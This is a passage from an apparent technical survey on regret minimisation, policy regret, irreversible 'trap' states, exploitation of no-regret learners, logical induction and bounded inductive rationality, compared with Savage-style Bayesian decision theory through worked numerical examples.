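Ordinary regret favours the defector, because it holds the opponent's actual moves fixed. The defector has no regret, because always cooperating would have earned only 3 against the moves it faced. The cooperator has a regret of 200, because always defecting would have earned 500 against the moves it faced. Each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to a learner's regret relative to constant defection. Every no-regret learner therefore cooperates in a fraction of rounds that shrinks toward zero, and its average payoff against tit-for-tat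 falls to about 1.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a benchmark that includes the opponent's reactions. Let the loss ℓ in round t depend on all the learner's actions a(1), ..., a(t) up to that round. The two kinds of regret are then

ordinary regret = Σ ℓ(a(1), ..., a(t)) − min over b of Σ ℓ(a(1), ..., a(t−1), b),

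policy regret = Σ ℓ(a(1), ..., a(t)) − min over b of Σ ℓ(b, ..., b).

Ordinary regret compares the learner's payoff with what a fixed action b would have earned against the same opponent moves, even though an opponent who reacts to the learner might have responded differently to b. Policy regret instead uses what the learner would have earned by playing b from the start, with the opponent reacting to b. The two are equal if the opponent ignores the learner's moves. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 104 over 100 rounds and constant cooperation earns 300, so defection has a policy regret of 196 and cooperation has none.

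Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can reduce its ordinary regret either by lowering its own loss or by provoking the opponent into making every alternative look bad too. Constant defection reduces regret in the second way. The regret bound for exponential weights still holds against an opponent who reacts, but it no longer shows that the learner has done well.

### Why the opponent's memory matters

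No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the learner chooses A in the first round with probability at least 1/2. The opponent sets all losses to 0 in that round. If the learner chose A, the opponent sets all losses to 1 in every later round, and otherwise leaves them at 0. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2, while always choosing B would have given a loss of 0. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because both actions have the same loss in every round.

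This opponent reacts to the learner's first move for the rest of the game. If an opponent's reactions instead depend only on the learner's last m moves, the learner can keep its policy regret low by repeating each action for a while.

1. Choose: ask an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as EXP3, for an action.
2. Repeat: take that action for τ rounds in a row, where τ is larger than m.
3. Report: give the algorithm the average loss over those τ rounds as if it were the loss of a single round, and return to step 1.

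Earlier batches can affect only the first m rounds of each new batch. For tit-for-tat, m = 1. With batches of 24 rounds, a batch of cooperation that follows defection yields 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round, an average of 2.88. A batch of defection that follows cooperation yields 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 1.17. The algorithm therefore learns to cooperate.

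If the bandit algorithm's regret after J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret after T rounds is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer batches to learn from. For EXP3 the best τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, this guarantees an expected payoff of about 2.37 per round over 10,000 rounds and 2.87 over a million.

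Arora, Dinitz and colleagues report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that no bandit algorithm can improve on regret of order T^(2/3). They also show that low regret by one standard can force high regret by the other. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a learner can earn close to 3 per round only by cooperating most of the time, and its ordinary regret then grows in proportion to T.

The conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that change their behaviour only slowly, such as exponential weights. Changing a few of one player's moves then hardly affects how the other plays, so low ordinary regret implies low policy regret, at least if policy regret counts only reactions to recent moves. But two such players in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting. Neither could do better by cooperating alone, though each gets 1 per round, whereas two tit-for-tat players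 would each get 3.

Policy regret is also a weak standard when it compares the learner only with constant actions. If an opponent gives a reward of 1 whenever the learner switches actions and 0 otherwise, a learner that never switches gets no reward but has no policy regret. Richer strategies can serve as the benchmark instead, but *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) states that low regret against the strongest such benchmark can be impossible to achieve efficiently, even if the opponent's memory is bounded. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a fixed class of strategies that may depend on what the learner has seen, and assumes that the opponent's response settles once the learner has kept the same strategy for m episodes.

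### Irreversible choices

A learner's choice can have permanent effects even without an opponent. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other to a room that gives none, and neither room has an exit. If the learner opens the left door with probability q, its expected shortfall over T rounds is qT when the left room is the bad one and (1 − q)T when the right room is. These add up to T, so the expected shortfall is at least T/2 in one of the two cases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits an example of this kind to Marcus Hutter, in which the rooms are called heaven and hell.

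*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Many algorithms with regret guarantees explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Some versions of regret don't count the damage, because they compare the learner only with what it could still achieve. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that an agent already in a trap counts as successful by such a standard, since nothing it could do there would be better.

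The usual remedy is to assume that the learner can recover from any mistake, so that switching to the best policy later regains most of the value. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) points out that this is a very strong assumption for an agent with a constant discount factor. At δ = 0.99, an error that takes 100 rounds to repair can lose the learner up to 63 per cent of the remaining discounted value, however late it occurs. For the assumption to hold, recovery would have to become faster and faster as the game went on.

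A Bayesian can still act on her prior, though she may be wrong and can't correct the mistake. Suppose she can also stay outside permanently and earn 0.6 per round. She opens the left door if she gives the left room a probability of 0.8 of being the good one, and stays outside if she thinks the two rooms are equally likely to be good. The no-regret standard doesn't distinguish between these choices, because each has regret proportional to T in at least one possible world. Savage's minimax regret rule favors staying outside, because that has a regret of 0.4 per round whichever room is good, and every other option has a larger maximum regret.

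Another solution is to let the learner ask someone who knows the environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner's objective is to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of never causing a catastrophe. With an average loss of 0.001 per round, which is excellent by the no-regret standard, the learner has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds.

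Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help will almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, their algorithm's regret and rate of asking for help both tend to zero. The mentor supplies knowledge that the Bayesian would need in her prior.

### When the payoffs depend on the learner's probabilities

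In the examples so far, the environment reacts to past actions. It could also react to a prediction of the current one. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills boxes with prizes according to what he expects a person to choose. Let p be the probability that the learner takes the first of two actions. The predictor knows p and sets the payoffs before the learner acts:

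- first action: 1/4 + p/2
- second action: 1/4 + p/2 + p/4

If the learner takes the first action with probability p, its expected payoff is 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4. The second action's payoff is never lower than the first's and is p/4 higher in expectation, so the learner's regret is p × p/4 = p²/4.

| p | First action pays | Second action pays | Expected payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
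| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Expected payoff and regret both rise with p, so a learner that minimizes regret always takes the second action and earns 0.25, the lowest possible expected payoff. Its regret is low only because its choice makes the action it didn't take less valuable.

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. One side would defend the second action, because the payoffs are already fixed when the learner acts and the second action's payoff is at least as high as the first's. The other side would reply that learners certain to take the first action earn three times as much. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but think it undesirable for a standard of rationality to require the lowest possible payoff. Their inductive agents learn from the payoffs they receive, rather than from the payoffs of actions they did not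 take.

The second example removes the conflict between the two actions by giving both the same reward, 1/4 + p/2. The learner then has no regret whatever it does, but its reward is 0.75 if it always takes the first action and 0.25 if it never does. Even someone who accepts regret minimization gets no guidance from it here.

### How a strategic opponent can exploit a learner

An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can exploit it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calls such an opponent the optimizer and compares his payoff with the game's Stackelberg value, the most he could get by publicly committing to one mixture of actions and letting the other player choose the best response. If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, the optimizer can get close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing a suitable mixture in every round.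 The learner then faces a stable environment and learns to respond to it.

He can sometimes get much more by changing his behaviour over time. This version of their example gives the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer would like to play Bottom against Right, but if he commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid. So he plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The table shows what happens if the learner plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

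| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

Mid's total falls to −500 during the first half. Mid is the best response throughout the second half, but its total doesn't return to zero until the last round. The optimizer earns 0.9 per round. The learner earns nothing overall, which is as much as any fixed action would have earned, so it has no regret. Exponential weights and other mean-based algorithms switch more gradually, but in a long game the optimizer can exploit them in the same way.

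A learner with low swap regret would not be exploited this way. The learner here has a swap regret of 450, because it would have gained that much by replacing Right with Mid. If a learner has low swap regret, each action it takes must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play in the rounds where it takes that action, so the optimizer can't earn much more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that low ordinary regret is enough if the learner has only two actions or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse: for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can gain far more than his Stackelberg value.

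The protection can be slow to take effect. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a game in which the learner loses very little by doing what the leader wants. Suppose that when the leader plays Up, Left gives the leader 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the leader 0 and the learner 0.01. When the leader plays Down, both get 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's best response whenever the leader uses Up at all. But if the leader plays Up half the time and the learner always plays Left, the leader gets 5,000 over 10,000 rounds and the learner's swap regret is only 50.

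Low swap regret is also not enough in games where players have private information or make several moves in sequence. In a result Hartline describes, a seller repeatedly offers goods to a buyer with a private value for them. If the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, the seller can extract the buyer's entire surplus, which is more than an ordinary monopolist could earn. Algorithms that keep stronger forms of swap regret low prevent this.

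With several learners, the optimizer may do worse than his Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners and shows that the optimizer can still guarantee a version of that value in which the learners respond to his commitment with a correlated equilibrium.

These results limit the optimizer's gains but don't put a limit on the learner's losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that always defects has no swap regret and cannot be exploited, but it earns only about 1 per round against tit-for-tat.

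Coherence doesn't protect an agent from exploitation either. Suppose a Bayesian in the game with Left, Mid and Right believes that the optimizer plays Top with a fixed but unknown probability, and has a uniform prior over it. She expects future play to match past frequencies. For about the first ten rounds she takes Right, because she isn't yet sure enough of Top to risk Left. After that, she makes the same choices as the learner in the table. Since she is certain that her moves don't affect the optimizer's, she has no reason to plan beyond the current round. A Bayesian whose prior gave enough weight to a switch from Top to Bottom halfway through would soon move to Mid.

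## Learners that are also uncertain about mathematics

So far the learner has been uncertain only about what its environment will do. A finite reasoner is also uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Coherence rules out this second kind of uncertainty because it requires logical omniscience. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who is still unsure of it.

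Two standards do without logical omniscience. Logical induction is a standard for degrees of belief, and bounded inductive rationality is a standard for choices.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book condition by limiting the bookmaker's computing power. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. It must buy or sell shares at that price, and each share pays 1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists what follows from the axioms. By day n, for instance, it may have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

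A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its running time on day n may grow only polynomially with n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

Many sentences remain unproved on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence "true" or "false" in a way that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

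Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10, the most the trader could have lost before then is 4.5, on nine shares. From day 10 on, its profit grows by 0.5 per day without limit, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover proves that at least one of two sentences is true but cannot prove either one individually. If their prices are 0.2 and 0.3, a trader can buy one share of each for a total of 0.5, and the pair is worth at least 1 in every plausible world.

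### How the reasoner finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. On day n, their algorithm works as follows.

1. Collect: take the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. Budget: copy each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scale down any order that could take a copy's losses beyond its budget.
3. Combine: add up all the orders, giving trader k's copy with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b).
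4. Price: search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^−n in any world.

The search in step 4 succeeds because the orders are continuous. Suppose we raise the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lower the price of every sentence it would sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it cannot gain. Vovk's forecaster protects herself from a sceptic in the same way, but sets only one price each day.

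The combined trader gains less than 1 in total over all time. After weighting, the copies can lose a combined total of at most 2, so trader k's copy with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) from day k on. For the tenth trader with a budget of 5, this limit is 98,304. As with the Bayesian mixture, the limit depends on the prior weight. It is finite for every trader on the list, so none exploits the market.

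### What the prices learn

Several results follow from the fact that any persistent flaw in the prices would make some trader rich. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining about 0.2 each time.

The limiting prices are coherent. The limiting price is 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. If two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Any other limits would allow a trader to make the same riskless profit every day.

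Coherence in the limit is easy for theorems alone, since a reasoner could price every sentence at 0 until the theorem prover lists it. A logical inductor also has to recognise patterns before it sees the proofs. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program proves the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2", but this may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n still tends to 1. If that price were below 0.9 too often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the profit.

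If no efficient method can predict certain remote decimal digits of pi, the reasoner's probability that a given one is a 7 tends to 0.1. It stays near 0.1 until the reasoner has time to compute the digit.

A logical inductor doesn't become certain of every true generalisation. If arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor that uses the axioms of arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction within any computable number of steps. But those axioms can't prove their own consistency, so the probability it assigns to there never being a contradiction stays below 1, even in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of every generalisation whose instances are all true.

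### Calibration when the truth arrives late

Logical inductors are calibrated in a weaker sense than Foster and Vohra's forecaster. Suppose a program can efficiently list a sequence of sentences, each of which the theorem prover will eventually prove or disprove, and on day n the inductor assigns a probability to the nth sentence. Among the sentences given probabilities close to 0.8, the fraction that are true comes close to 0.8 infinitely often. If that fraction converges, its limit is close to 0.8.

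In between, the fraction of sentences that are true can be far from the reasoner's probabilities. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a different remote digit of pi determines whether each group's sentences are all true or all false. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should give every sentence a probability of 0.5. But each group contains at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a group, at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent of them are true.

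A weather forecaster avoids this problem because she learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, whereas the theorem prover may settle a sentence only long after the reasoner has priced thousands of others like it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result when feedback is timely. If an efficient rule selects some of the sentences, and a polynomial-time program could settle each selected sentence before the next one is due, then the average difference between price and truth on those sentences tends to zero.

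The sequence that Oakes and Dawid used against deterministic forecasters has a counterpart here. Let the nth sentence state that its own price on day n is below 0.8. Any price below 0.8 makes the sentence true, and any other price makes it false. The prices of these sentences tend to 0.8 and end up so close to it that a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price can't profit from knowing which side the price is on. Foster and Hart's smooth calibration avoids the same difficulty by ignoring small differences between forecasts.

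### How long a logical inductor takes

The algorithm is far too slow to use. In step 4, it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values. With 30 sentences, there are about a billion combinations. The running time also depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify that order.

A faster computer would not remove all the delay before a logical inductor gives provable sentences prices near 1. No computable rule can give, for every provable sentence and every level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Such a rule would let a program decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible in arithmetic. The program would search for a proof while checking whether the price is ever too low after the given day. Unprovable sentences would fail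 this check because their limiting prices are below 1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a logical inductor needs for a given task.

A logical inductor also makes no decisions, not even about which sentences to study. An agent could try to maximize expected utility using its prices as probabilities, but Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails unless the agent randomizes. The reason is that the market never tests its prices for the consequences of actions the agent doesn't take.

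### Promises and tests

Bounded inductive rationality, a two-part criterion proposed by Oesterheld and colleagues, uses only the rewards of options the agent takes. In each round, the agent chooses one option from a finite menu, announces an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its experts, called hypotheses, each recommend an option and promise a reward.

- No overestimation: the average of the agent's estimates minus its rewards tends to zero or below.
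- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and the total reward in these tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Both parts are needed. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, while one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis because no hypothesis can give a higher estimate.

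Promises make it possible to compare hypotheses that the agent tests on different menus. Suppose the menus alternate between {0.1, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}, and the agent's reward is the number it chooses. If the agent tests "take the larger number" on the first menu and "take the smaller number" on the second, the tests yield 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. But "take the larger number" can promise 0.4 on the first menu and 0.9 on the second, and following it yields those rewards, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times.

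### A digit of pi or a sure 0.6

Suppose in round t the agent chooses between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a ticket that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. From round 333 on, the digit's position exceeds 10^100. A logically omniscient agent takes the ticket exactly when the digit is 1, but an agent that can't compute the digit can't follow this rule.

The hypothesis "take the sure 0.6", with a promised reward of 0.6, always yields that reward. No test can count against it, so the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also reach at least 0.6 in the long run. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, the ticket yields only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the sure 0.6 in nearly every round.

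If the sure amount is 0.4 instead, the relevant hypothesis is "take the ticket", with a promise of 0.49. As long as the agent's choice of when to test it is unrelated to the digits, the tests yield 0.5 on average, which exceeds the promise. The agent's estimate must therefore reach 0.49, and the same argument works for any promise below 0.5. In the long run, the agent takes the ticket in nearly every round.

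Both conclusions depend on a long series of similar choices. The criterion gives no guidance to someone who chooses only once between the sure 0.6 and a single digit.

### An offer that pays only those who refuse it

In another example, the agent can take a sure 0.5 or accept an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure 0.5 in the same round, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs cannot choose optimally here. If it knows that it will take the sure 0.5, the offer is worth 1 and it should accept. If it knows that it will accept, the offer is worth nothing and it should take the 0.5.

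An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion learns to choose a sure 0.5 over an offer that pays nothing whenever the agent accepts it. The hypothesis that recommends the sure 0.5 and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always right, so the agent must earn at least 0.5 on average. To do so, it must refuse the offer in nearly every round.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets the criterion by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero.

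1. Bid: each hypothesis bids its promise or the balance of its account, whichever is lower.
2. Act: the agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and announces the bid as its estimate.
3. Settle: the winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Top up: every hypothesis receives a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis i in round t.

In the table, two hypotheses compete to choose between the sure 0.6 and the ticket. "Ticket" promises 0.9 and starts with 2 in its account, while "sure" promises 0.6 and starts with 1. The digits in the first three rounds are 0, 1 and 0. The table leaves out the allowances.

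| Round | Bids of "ticket" and "sure" | Reward | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0 | 1.1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1 | 1.2, 1 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0 | 0.3, 1 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3, 1 |

"Ticket" can't win again until its allowance has built up, whereas "sure" gets back exactly what it pays.

The account balances add up to the total allowances plus the total rewards, minus the total estimates. No account can fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance. With the allowance in step 4, that limit is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round. The agent also covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, its balance must be lower than its promise, so it must have lost nearly all its allowance in tests. Its total allowance grows without limit, so its losses do too.

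The allowance also determines how soon a hypothesis is tried. Under the formula in step 4, the tenth hypothesis's allowance alone would take about 6 × 10^25 rounds to add up to 0.6. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) reduces this to about 940 rounds, but raises the limit on overestimation after 10,000 rounds from 0.0016 per round to about 0.033. Choosing an allowance is similar to choosing a learning rate in exponential weights.

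### What the criterion guarantees

Oesterheld and colleagues prove five main theorems.

The first concerns running time. If every hypothesis runs in time of order g(t) in round t, the agent can run the auction in time of order g(t) times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. It does this by starting with a few hypotheses and adding others gradually.

An agent generally needs the extra time. If it ran in time of order g(t), one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis or have evidence against it. The argument applies whenever the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds.

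The third theorem generalises the argument about the sure 0.6. If the agent can efficiently identify an option and compute a minimum reward for it, its long-run average reward is at least the average of these minimums. In particular, if the agent can always walk away without loss, nobody can extract money from it for ever. This protection holds only in the limit, whereas coherence rules out a sure loss from the first bet.

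The fourth theorem does the same for lotteries. Suppose an option's rewards have a mean that the agent can compute, and no rule within the agent's time limit can pick out rounds with a different average. The agent then earns at least that mean on average, whether the rewards are truly random or only look random, as remote digits of pi do. So if every option is an independent lottery with a mean that is easy to compute, the agent does as well as an expected utility maximizer in the long run.

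The fifth theorem is about two such agents that play a game repeatedly. Each must earn at least the highest payoff it could guarantee by always taking the same action. For any joint distribution of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of agents comes arbitrarily close to that distribution. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents can therefore learn to cooperate and earn about 3 each, whereas no-regret learners end up defecting.

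In the proof, the agents cooperate in most rounds and test no hypotheses in those rounds. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests ambitious hypotheses while the other takes the action that harms the tester most. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 4 is therefore tested only against a defector, earns 1, and loses credibility, although it would have earned 5 in the cooperative rounds. This works only if someone designs the two agents together, as with the drivers who always pay a useless fee. The theorem shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but gives no reason to expect it from agents designed separately.

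### Comparison with no-regret learning

No-regret learning depends on the rewards that untaken options would have given. Even a bandit algorithm's guarantee refers to these rewards, although they are never observed. In logical induction, the theorem prover settles sentences whether or not anyone has traded them, so all traders can be scored. Bounded inductive rationality doesn't define rewards for untaken options.

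This matters for the offer that would pay only those who refuse it. If a deterministic agent takes the sure 0.5 in a fraction f of rounds, it earns f/2 per round. Against the same payoffs, always accepting the offer would have earned f, and always taking the sure 0.5 would have earned 0.5. At least one of these exceeds f/2 by 0.25 or more, so every deterministic agent has regret proportional to the number of rounds. Yet always taking the sure 0.5 earns as much as any deterministic agent can. Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion also favours the higher-reward action over the lower-regret one in the Newcomb-like problem of the last section.

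A no-regret learner can handle the offer by randomizing, if the offer's payoff doesn't depend on the learner's random draw. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can nearly always randomize this way, but they don't want a standard of rationality to depend on it. Neither the auction nor a logical inductor's prices require randomness.

Because the auction uses no randomness, an opponent who can predict its choices can make the agent lose every round of a guessing game. Someone guessing by coin toss would win about half the rounds. The agent still meets the criterion, because every hypothesis that predicts a higher reward fails its tests.

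The greatest advantage of no-regret learning is that algorithms such as exponential weights have useful guarantees over a finite number of rounds. Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality constrain only long-run behavior, so they allow arbitrary prices or choices for the first million rounds. The specific algorithms that satisfy these criteria have some explicit bounds, such as the one on overestimation, but these don't usefully limit how long the learner may take to do well.

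Neither theory combines coherent beliefs with good choices. A logical inductor's prices become coherent, but they don't determine how an agent should act. An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion learns how to act, but the criterion only compares the agent's estimates with promises and rewards, and doesn't require the estimates to be consistent with one another in the way probabilities are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply the kind of coherence logical inductors achieve. They also conjecture that a logical inductor with randomization, or something that looks random enough, could be used to build an agent that satisfies their criterion.

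## Whether a performance guarantee can replace the axioms as a norm

Savage meant his axioms as a norm that a person can use to correct her own decisions. A regret theorem describes what an algorithm achieves. It gives her a reason to use the algorithm only if the losses measure what she cares about, the experts are the right comparison, and a low total loss over many rounds matters to the decision she faces.

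### Where the losses come from

A learner needs a numerical loss for every outcome to compute regret, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine those numbers. Suppose a commuter prefers staying dry without an umbrella to carrying one, and prefers carrying one to getting soaked. Let the losses be 0, c and 1, where c can be any number between 0 and 1 that fits her ranking. Over ten mornings, three of them wet, always carrying an umbrella has a total loss of 10c, and never carrying one has a total loss of 3. If she always carries an umbrella, she has no regret when c = 0.2 but a regret of 0.1 per morning when c = 0.4.

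In expected utility theory, c is the chance of rain at which she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and leaving it. She can find c without a prior by imagining a wheel with known odds in place of the weather. But her answers form a consistent scale only if her preferences among such gambles satisfy the axioms for known probabilities. The guarantees can therefore replace the prior, but not the part of the theory that produces utilities. Regret also requires losses to add up across rounds, an assumption Savage's axioms don't make. His theory can attach a utility to a whole run of mornings, so three soakings in a row can be worse than three spread over a month.

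One reply is that the prior was the part that most needed replacing. Gilboa and colleagues point out that reason constrains beliefs more than tastes. Someone who buys a painting may be wrong about the probability of theft, but not about which painting she likes more.

Measuring losses in money avoids some of the difficulty. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions with at most a dollar at stake in each, and uses exponential weights with two experts. With 99 per cent probability, its total falls short of the better expert's by at most 211 dollars (59 for the regret bound and 152 for chance). An owner who cares only about the final total and is willing to ignore the remaining 1 per cent can use this figure without a utility scale. She can't rely on it if the firm might go bankrupt before the end, or if a dollar is worth more to her in a bad year than in a good one. Minutes of delay can also be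 added up, but using them as losses assumes that ten one-minute delays are as bad as a single ten-minute delay.

Utilities can also come from judgements about past records. In *Axioms for a Class of Algorithms of Sequential Decision Making*, Agastya and Slinko consider a person who repeatedly chooses among at least three actions, sees the prize each action would have brought, and ranks the actions after every possible history. They impose three axioms.

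- The ranking of two actions depends only on the prizes of those two.
- If two actions have brought every prize equally often, the person is indifferent between them.
- If all actions bring the same prize in a round, the ranking stays the same.

They prove that such a person ranks actions as if each prize had a utility and she were comparing the actions' total utilities so far. The utilities can be inferred from her rankings. If the commuter ranks an action that led to ten mornings with an umbrella above one that led to seven dry mornings without an umbrella and three soakings, then c is at most 0.3. If she ranks it below an action that led to eight dry mornings without an umbrella and two soakings, then c is at least 0.2. Longer histories narrow the range, and in the limit only one utility scale fits the rankings.

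This gives a scale without states or a prior, but the second axiom makes the order of the prizes irrelevant. Agastya and Slinko interpret this as a belief that a stable random process produces the prizes. Their person also takes the top-ranked action, which is the follow-the-leader rule, so an opponent can make her lose in every round. Exponential weights with equal prior weights ranks the actions in the same order and satisfies the same axioms. It differs only in drawing an action at random instead of taking the top-ranked one.

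### Undominated rules and priors

Someone who judges decision rules by their performance may still end up with a prior. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under general conditions, a person loses nothing by considering only Bayesian rules and limits of such rules. With finitely many states, a rule is undominated exactly when some prior makes it optimal.

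The three acts used earlier to illustrate minimax regret also illustrate this result. Act a pays 10 or 0, b pays 5 or 4, and c pays 0 or 12, and a mixture of a and c dominates b. If p is the probability of the first state, a has a higher expected payoff than b when p is above 4/9, and c has a higher one when p is below 8/13. These ranges cover every p, so b is not optimal under any prior. The general proof plots each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state. The rules and their mixtures form a convex region. If the region contains no point that is lower than a given rule in every coordinate, a flat boundary separates the region from the set of all such lower points, and the slope of that boundary gives the prior.

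A game of T rounds can be treated as a single decision whose states are the possible sequences of outcomes. If the opponent fixes the sequence in advance, any learner is therefore either dominated or acts like a Bayesian with some prior over sequences. Good learners may be coherent in this sense, but in coin guessing so is every other plan. Every plan makes T/2 mistakes on average over all sequences, so no plan dominates another, and every plan is optimal for someone who believes that the coin is fair. One such plan always guesses the side that has come up less often. If every toss is heads, this plan is wrong in nearly every round and its regret is close to T, so a regret bound rules it out even though it is coherent.

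Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, proved a closer link between worst-case regret and Bayesian decisions. Applying von Neumann's minimax theorem to each round, starting with the last, they showed that the opponent does no worse by going first. He announces the probabilities of the next outcome, and the learner chooses the best reply. It follows that

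lowest guaranteed regret = maximum over random processes of (expected loss of a learner who knows the process − expected loss of the best expert in hindsight).

The result requires bounded losses, and either losses that are convex in the learner's choice or a learner who may randomize.

Suppose a learner predicts three coin tosses and is compared with two experts, "always heads" and "always tails". If the coin is fair, every learner makes 1.5 mistakes on average and the better expert makes 0.75, so no learner can guarantee a regret below 0.75, and exactly one plan guarantees 0.75.

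1. Guess the first toss at random.
2. Guess that the second toss repeats the first with probability 3/4.
3. If the first two tosses agree, guess that result again. If they differ, guess at random.

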